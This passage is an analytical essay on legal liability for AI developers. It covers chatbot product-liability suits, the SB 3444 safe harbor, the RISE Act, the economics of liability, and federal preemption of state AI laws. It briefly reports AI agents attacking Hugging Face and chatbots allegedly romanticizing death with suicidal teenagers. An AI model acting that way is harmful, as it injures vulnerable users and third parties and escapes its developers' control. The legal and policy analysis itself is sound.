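But she would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. The judges refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. They distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be similar. A chatbot resembles both books and tools, since it produces text but a company designs its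 behavior, including how readily it agrees with people.

Causation is harder to prove when someone else commits the harmful act. If a man poisons his neighbor with a recipe from a chatbot, the developer will argue that the man caused the death. Courts don't always accept this argument. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by a burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. Similarly, a developer that builds safeguards against poisoners would struggle to argue that a poisoner was unforeseeable. It can still argue that the man would have found the recipe in a library. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions.

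### Why novelty makes fault hard to judge

Existing law partly addresses Calo's worry about machines that surprise even their makers, because a company can be liable if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if it couldn't have foreseen the exact sequence of events. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not foresee even the general kind of harm.

The defense that nobody foresaw the harm gets weaker with every incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If another company's agents carried out a similar attack in 2027, its lawyers would struggle to make that defense to a jury.

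The standard of care is also uncertain. Jurors often compare a defendant with other careful companies in the same business, but AI developers test their models in different ways and keep changing their methods. Following industry custom isn't always enough to avoid liability. In a 1932 case, two barges sank in a storm because the tugboats towing them had no working radios and their crews missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt "new and available devices". Novelty can therefore count against a company, which may have to use a cheap new safety method before its rivals do.

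AI's novelty also causes problems for the injured person. The company holds the test results and design documents, and perhaps neither side can explain why the model produced a particular sentence. When the rules are unclear, the side that can afford a longer lawsuit has an advantage.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay him because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

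Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". He called that "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

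The words about a separate entity are Rivers's summary of Air Canada's argument, so the airline may not have meant that. The argument would fail even if its premise were true, because employees are separate legal persons and their employers are still generally liable for what they tell customers. The decision does not bind other courts.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI, whose users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, had a more serious defense. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders.

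Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech that users had a right to receive. It relied on cases in which courts had dismissed suits blaming songs and games for deaths. It was asking for the same protection that a record company has, not for special treatment because of AI.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together would qualify. She also treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas in its output.

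I think the second part of her ruling is better. If chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, a government could ban chatbots from criticizing it. Requiring age checks doesn't restrict the ideas a chatbot can express. But the distinction is hard to apply when the alleged defect is what the chatbot tends to say. No appeals court will resolve this in Garcia's case, because she and several other families settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

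Character.AI did not base its motion on Section 230, which protects online services from many claims over what other people post. The protection does not extend to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, which seems to include a chatbot's developer. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. A developer could reply that its model only rearranges other people's words. That is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, as a search engine can do without liability, but much less so when it writes something to a teenager that nobody has posted.

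### The suits against OpenAI

Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most of the plaintiffs allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and did not end the conversation when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Habib said the chatbot had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

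OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. The families reply that they are suing over design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI's argument isn't specific to AI, since many software companies could make it. If it succeeds, the families can still sue for negligence, which requires proving that OpenAI was careless. The question was still open at the start of December 2026.

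On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging mainly that it told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Under consumer protection law, a state can usually win by showing that a company misled people, which is easier than proving that its product caused a particular death. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

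OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by pointing to its parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". In that statement, OpenAI objected to being singled out but did not request immunity.

### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill under which developers of frontier models would not be liable for "critical harms" if they met certain conditions. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, in February 2026.

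- A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.
- A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways. Either somebody made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person.
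- The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It must have published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. The federal option resembles what OpenAI proposed to the White House in 2025. A developer could skip the publications for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

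The bill was narrower than some news reports suggested. For example, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) listed developing a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but the bill also required the casualties or the property damage. The bill would not have affected the suits over suicides.

But within its scope the bill would have changed a lot. Negligence covers a developer that should have known about a danger, while recklessness normally requires proof that it knew about a serious danger and went ahead anyway. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted by Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, objected that for highly dangerous activities the law typically doesn't require fault at all. A developer that broke its own safety protocol could lose its immunity, so Munis was a little unfair to report that the bill had no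 way to enforce the protocol. The bigger problem is that the developer would write the protocol. The bill listed topics to cover, including testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but set no minimum level of safety.

Strangely, it could also have left a developer liable to victims' families if the developer's carelessness helped a terrorist kill 99 people, but owing nothing to anyone if 100 died.

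OpenAI backed the bill in April. A spokesperson said approaches like this one reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for federal rules. Her argument supports uniform rules but not immunity, since a federal rule could also make developers fully liable.

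Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused the death, injury or severe emotional distress of a child.

OpenAI later disavowed the safe harbor. The bill missed several deadlines, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, with no recorded committee vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action in July.

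Illinois instead enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028. The Daily Herald reported that its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which he said government safeguards had made safer. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, only state officials can enforce the law, so injured people cannot sue under it. The law does not bar them from bringing an ordinary negligence suit.

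### The RISE Act and Europe's withdrawn directive

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a different kind of safe harbor in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients.

| | SB 3444 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Certain disasters | AI errors in professional work |
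| What the developer publishes | Safety protocol and test results | Technical documentation, including known limits |
| What forfeits protection | Intent or recklessness | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud |
| Whom victims can still sue | The criminal, if there is one | The professional |

The RISE Act is easier to defend because it leaves the patient or client someone to sue, who usually has insurance. A doctor can also check an AI's advice against the patient's condition, but she can't check how the developer trained the model. Under the Act, she might have to pay for a mistake that only the developer could have prevented. Drug companies get a more limited version of this protection. A company that properly warns doctors about a drug's risks generally doesn't have to warn each patient, but it is still liable for a contaminated batch. Congress has not passed the RISE Act.

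The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to help injured people prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That same day, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The timing made people suspect American pressure, but the proposal had been stuck for years, and the Commission was already trying to reduce regulation to make Europe more competitive.

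The withdrawal spared AI companies a new burden but did not exempt them from liability, since national negligence law still applies. The EU had also revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, including AI. Those rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and give claimants similar help with evidence and proof. They do not cover some harms that the directive would have covered, such as discrimination by a hiring system.

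### What did Bessent refuse?

On September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee not to give AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026)).

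Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations, which would not protect any company if its model hurt someone. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes his request, which begins "For antitrust reasons." The Treasury Secretary's advice to lawmakers sounds like a rejection of immunity from injury suits, but that is not what Amodei had requested.

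Bessent's description fits the antitrust waiver better. He told the committee that the laboratories wanted to slow down together but were asking for "a waiver on liability" first. The confusion may have started with the phrase "antitrust liability", which Law360 used to describe what companies had requested from Congress and regulators. FedScoop and Wright also mentioned OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, which did concern injuries but had stalled in May.

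Bessent repeated his position on CNBC the following week, saying that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident and that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This is reasonable as a statement about tort law, but Bessent was replying to a request that Amodei had not made. Amodei wanted several companies to slow down together.

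### When the damage is larger than the company

Bessent's theory is that companies will be careful if they have to pay for the harm they cause. That incentive is weaker when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $100 billion disaster. It cares only about money, and courts make it pay whenever it has taken less than reasonable care. The last column shows its costs under a safe harbor that requires only a published protocol and report.

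| Precautions | Spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected cost, negligence law | Developer's expected cost, safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Protocol and report | $5 million | 0.9% | $900 million | $95 million | $5 million |
| The above plus thorough testing | $50 million | 0.4% | $400 million | $90 million | $50 million |
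| All that plus a long delay and tighter security | $250 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $250 million | $250 million |

The public would be best off if the developer spent $250 million on testing, because the last $200 million would prevent $300 million of expected harm. A court that weighed costs against benefits would call this reasonable care. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so a 0.4% chance of disaster amounts to an expected loss of $40 million, which is less than the extra $200 million. Negligence law makes the developer more careful, but the developer still spends only $50 million and accepts the remaining risk.

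Under the safe harbor, the company spends only $5 million, and the expected harm to the public rises from $400 million to $900 million.

A more demanding safe harbor could do better than negligence law. If legislators required precautions that cost $80 million, the developer would agree, because it would otherwise expect to spend $90 million on precautions and liability combined. But if they required the full $250 million, it would refuse and spend only $50 million on precautions. A safe harbor can't get a company to spend more than the company would otherwise expect to lose.

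The example is somewhat unfair to SB 3444, because a developer that skipped $45 million of testing, knowing it would cut the risk by more than half, might well be reckless and lose its protection. But the victims would have to prove that the developer knew this.

In another respect, the example makes SB 3444 look better than it was. The bill would have applied to damage of $1 billion or more, and Anthropic could afford a copyright settlement larger than that. A company its size can pay for a $1 billion accident in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it the right incentive. The bill would have removed that threat for accidents that large developers can afford, as well as for those that would bankrupt them.

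### The case for safe harbors

One of the two good arguments for safe harbors is that developers need to know the standard in advance. After a disaster, jurors decide what reasonable care required, and by then the missing precaution looks obvious. A developer that can't predict their decision might withhold a useful model, or spend money on a paper trail instead of on safety. A good safe harbor specifies what developers must do to be safe, but SB 3444 mostly specified what they must publish.

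The other argument for limiting liability is that insurers find it hard to price an open-ended risk with no accident record. They had the same problem with nuclear reactors in the 1950s. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Limits on liability might persuade more insurers to offer coverage, but SB 3444, unlike the Price-Anderson Act, did not require companies to buy it. Complete immunity moves the risk to the victims, who would have to insure themselves, without making it easier to insure.

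The policy analyst Dean Ball has called a federal liability standard the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the AI industry to unite behind, according to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*. He described a bargain in which developers would be protected from most liability. Whether that would be a good bargain depends on what the public gets in return. If an independent body had to certify that a model met real safety requirements, the public would get something for giving up its right to sue. Another option is to let juries treat compliance as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care.

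### The case for stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who called SB 3444 "pretty indefensible", wants stricter liability for AI developers. In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argued for treating the development of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be liable for the resulting harm however careful they had been. Jurors would not have to decide how much testing is reasonable, which is one of the hardest questions a new technology raises.

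Strict liability alone wouldn't help with disasters whose damage exceeds a company's assets, so Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example, the developer couldn't pay $90 billion of the possible damage. If ten small accidents happened for every disaster, a court could add $9 billion to the damages for each small one. The developer could just about pay that, so it would face the cost of the whole risk before any disaster happened, and spending $250 million on precautions would become its cheapest option.

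This proposal is clever, but courts would have to estimate the probability of disasters that never occurred. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual injury. If a small accident did $10 million of damage, $9 billion in punitive damages would be 900 times that. And there may be no small accidents before the first large one. For the worst risks, I think a rule requiring the precautions is more reliable than any kind of lawsuit.

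Dickinson would let judges develop the law gradually, without new statutes in either direction. That is a reasonable way to deal with wrong medical advice or false statements about people, which happen often and produce many cases. The law develops more slowly when companies settle, as Character.AI did, and judges can't learn from experience about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Some legislators want to define AI companies' duties more clearly. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* would set out when companies are liable for harm from AI products, including companies that substantially change a product somebody else developed. In Congress, Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).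 A House Democrat has also proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

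## Has AI's importance justified setting aside state laws and federal rules?

Most tort law and nearly all AI statutes in the United States are state law. AI companies can seek relief from these laws in 50 legislatures or ask the federal government to override all the states at once. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have been trying to override state laws since the spring of 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute to do so, and the main House proposals had steadily narrowed.

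### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces (express preemption). Judges can also infer that a state law is displaced (implied preemption) if Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

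Congress can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can require employers to pay more. The rules for medical devices are closer to a ceiling, because a 1976 statute bars states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the statute blocked an injury suit over a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery, because federal regulators had approved the device. Unless Congress preserves tort claims, a ceiling can therefore block them as well as state regulations.

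The catheter's maker at least had to get federal approval first. Suppose instead that a state requires companies to test hiring software for racial bias, Congress then forbids states to regulate AI, and no federal law requires such a test. The software company could then stop testing, just as if all 50 states had exempted it, even though nobody voted for an exemption from bias testing. A rejected applicant could still sue under general civil rights law, but she would first have to find out what the software had done.

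### The 99–1 vote

House Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws in May 2025 by putting a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use, as well as general laws on matters such as fraud, discrimination and negligence. But the moratorium would have blocked statutes about particular uses of AI, such as hiring or political deepfakes, as well as statutes about building models, and it put no federal duties in their place.

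Senators negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Members of both parties objected to it, as did Republican governors, who were worried about child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise failed.

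### An order that could not repeal anything

A second attempt failed that autumn. A draft executive order leaked on November 20, 2025, and was then apparently put on hold, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The draft was more combative in tone than the final order and had no exceptions, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*.

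President Trump signed the final version on December 11. A president cannot void a state law by executive order, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave federal officials other jobs:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.
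- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose some leftover money from a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.
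- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The order also contains exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

Some of the order's legal theories are weak too. Trump argued that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. The order also relies on preemption by existing federal regulations, but there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

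On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's argument that such laws conflict with federal law starts from the order's claim that laws against algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results, which would deceive users. Even if a state law required a company to adjust its model's results, the company could usually obey both that law and the federal ban on deception by telling its customers about the adjustment.

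### What the Justice Department has litigated

Colorado's law, the first target, would have required companies to assess and manage the risk that AI would discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Addicting Info, the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because companies could avoid unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account.

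If that argument is right, a state also could not require human loan officers to avoid unequal outcomes, so the argument does not depend on AI's importance.

Colorado's governor signed a replacement law on May 14, before any court had ruled on the lawsuit. The new law takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system is used in an important decision about them, and it lets people ask for a human review. EPIC complained that it drops many of the old law's safety and testing requirements. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning a case, though the lawsuit may not be the main reason. Industry had opposed the old law from the start, and Colorado had already delayed it.

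In August the department took xAI's side again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The ban has less to do with competition against China than most other state AI laws do. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the department's filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion in someone else's lawsuit.

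At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling. By then the Justice Department had created another AI task force with nearly the opposite job, coordinating criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The June draft

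The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress included a national standard for AI. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) told companies that the recommendations changed no law. Companies still had to follow state requirements.

The first serious bipartisan proposal came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American AI Act would require large developers of frontier models to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed outside verifiers. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

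According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by replacing them with similar national duties that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would also preempt, at least in part, two other California laws. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Laws on the use of AI would remain in force, along with product liability, civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy law.

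The bipartisan AI draft would have replaced state frontier safety laws with federal rules. Its treatment of state laws on watermarks and training data was closer to an exemption, since voluntary standards would replace compulsory watermarks and small developers would no longer have to disclose anything about their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

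The draft also left the line between developing a model and using it unclear. It defined development as everything a developer did or directed before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, seems to regulate use, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, its lawyers could argue that the law regulates development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this kind of uncertainty for laws that affect training or testing.

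The draft lost support on both sides because of its preemption clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it "net-negative as written". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

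### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this restriction at the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). California's laws on training data and watermarks would probably survive because they are not about catastrophic risk.

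The federal rules would be stronger than in June. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. But suspension would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on that ground, so the bill would displace some federal powers as well as state ones.

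Two details favor developers more than the sponsors' summary suggests. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the July bill's has no expiry date. The bill's ban on state incident-reporting rules also covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. If someone stole a smaller model, such as one that designs proteins, the bill would not require its developer to report the theft, and states apparently could not require it either.

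The bill appears to leave tort law intact because it preserves "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers, including negligence law. But the June summary said the bill would preserve product liability claims by name, and the July text does not name them. The omission matters because the Supreme Court has previously treated tort duties as state "requirements".

### The Senate talks and the November revision

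The bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September would preempt state laws and, in return, create a federal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. Stan reported that the bill would cover only the most advanced models, that companies could go to court if the government blocked one, and that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders could not tell which state laws the bill would override. Injured people would be worse off than before if the bill displaced state negligence law and did not let them sue under the new federal duty.

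Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still thought any action that year would most likely come through the bill. The bill had not passed by early December.

Democrats won control of the House in November. On November 19, Trahan published a revised plan for the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Companies would get a national minimum but lose most of what they wanted from preemption, because California could still require more. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which is hard when a state sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but requires less detail.

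| Proposal | State laws that would fall | Federal rules in their place | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | AI-specific laws on both use and development | None | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 order | None directly | None | No court ruling |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically on model development | Safety plans, incident reports, verification | Gave way to the July bill |
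| FRONTIER Act, July | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits, incident reporting | The same duties, plus emergency orders | Not passed, under revision |
| Senate talks | AI laws, scope unpublished | Duty of care, power to block models | Not passed |
| November revision | Weaker laws only | A national minimum | Not passed |

The House proposals all left general consumer, civil rights and tort law in force. This limits the proposals significantly, because states have started using general law against AI companies. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes eight such suits against OpenAI in October.

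### Is the patchwork a good reason?

The best argument for preemption is that one state's rules can affect people in other states who had no say in them. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a California rule about how to train it is in practice a rule for Ohio too. Different state rules are also expensive to follow, and a start-up with two lawyers will struggle more than Google. OpenAI made this argument when it supported SB 3444 in Illinois.

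There is little evidence on the cost of differing state AI laws. Trump's order contains no estimate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that separate privacy laws in all 50 states could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That estimate doesn't cover AI laws, and it assumes that every state passes its own privacy law.

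State frontier safety laws are so far mostly consistent, with nearly the same definitions and duties in California, New York and Illinois. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and the other two give them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The heaviest duties apply only to large companies. The argument that state laws form a patchwork is stronger for California's training data law, which has no size threshold, and for rules on hiring or lending, where states have taken quite different approaches.

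The argument that the US must win the AI race adds little to this. Trump wrote that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. But he also credited his policies with trillions of dollars of investment, which arrived while states were passing AI laws. The cost of complying with 50 state laws also doesn't explain why a single national law should be "minimally burdensome".

States reply that they act because Congress has not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and that states had protected families while Congress stalled. Congress's record since 2025 supports this argument, since it has rejected a moratorium without passing any of the broader safety bills. The argument is strong against preemption that would put nothing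 in place of state laws, but weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would create an emergency power that no single state could use nationwide and whose audit rules are at least as demanding as those in most state laws.

### Waivers of federal rules

Preemption leaves federal rules alone, so companies that find those rules a poor fit need something else. Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, would create a federal regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test AI products under temporary waivers. An application would work like this:

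1. The company applies to OSTP, the White House's science and technology office. It names the rule it wants waived and explains the product's benefits, its risks to health, safety and consumers' money, and how it would reduce them.
2. OSTP sends the application to the agency that enforces the rule.
3. The agency has 90 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, OSTP can presume that it does not object.
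4. A company that is turned down can appeal to OSTP.
5. A successful company signs an agreement that lasts two years, and has to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. It can renew the agreement until it has had the waiver for ten years.

The bill is a better response to the novelty argument than a moratorium, because someone has to identify the rule that doesn't fit. But a short-staffed agency could waive a safety rule by failing to respond to a request, and appeals go to an office whose job includes promoting AI. Ten years is also a long time for an experiment. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

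### Utah's sandbox

Utah has run a sandbox since 2024, when it created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. These normally last 12 months. An early participant, ElizaChat, was building a mental health chatbot for teenagers and worried about breaking the rules on unlicensed therapy. The state agreed to give the company time to fix violations before penalizing it.

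The office's findings on mental health chatbots also helped shape a 2025 Utah law. Under the law, companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine and generally cannot sell what users tell it. A company that files and follows a safety policy gets a defense against claims that its chatbot is practicing without a license. Utah gave one company a temporary waiver and then passed a permanent law covering all companies, which is how supporters say sandboxes should work.

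Utah began a riskier trial around the start of 2026, allowing the start-up Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. The agreement excluded painkillers that can be abused and drugs for attention disorders, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure is the company's own and concerns urgent care, not renewals, so the doctors' reviews should be better evidence.

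Utah's waivers are much easier to defend than a national moratorium. Each one applies to a named company and a specific rule for a limited time, and the state can end it if something goes wrong. They are also small, and Utah cannot waive federal law, so the sandbox offers little evidence of whether OSTP could handle hundreds of applications from companies with far more at stake.

### Faster permits for data centers

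AI's strategic importance has led to clearer relief from environmental procedure, without an act of Congress. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. In July President Trump replaced that order and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the power lines and plants that serve them. He also told agencies to look for ways to exclude such projects from detailed environmental review. But federal environmental review applies only to federal decisions, such as leasing land or granting money, so many data centers on private land never needed it. State and local permits still apply, and in his December order Trump told his advisers not to seek preemption of state data center laws beyond general permitting reforms. National security is a poor reason to skip environmental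 review, though it may be a good reason to do it quickly. Agencies may exclude a category of projects only if such projects normally have no significant effect on the environment, and a data center's importance doesn't reduce the water it uses or the exhaust from its generators.

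## Are the factual claims behind the requests true?

The case for faster data center permits rests partly on competition with China, as does the case for much of the other relief AI companies have sought. This argument is easiest to check when it is applied to copyright. Lehane told the White House in 2025 that there was "little doubt" Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted works.

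### What Chinese law requires

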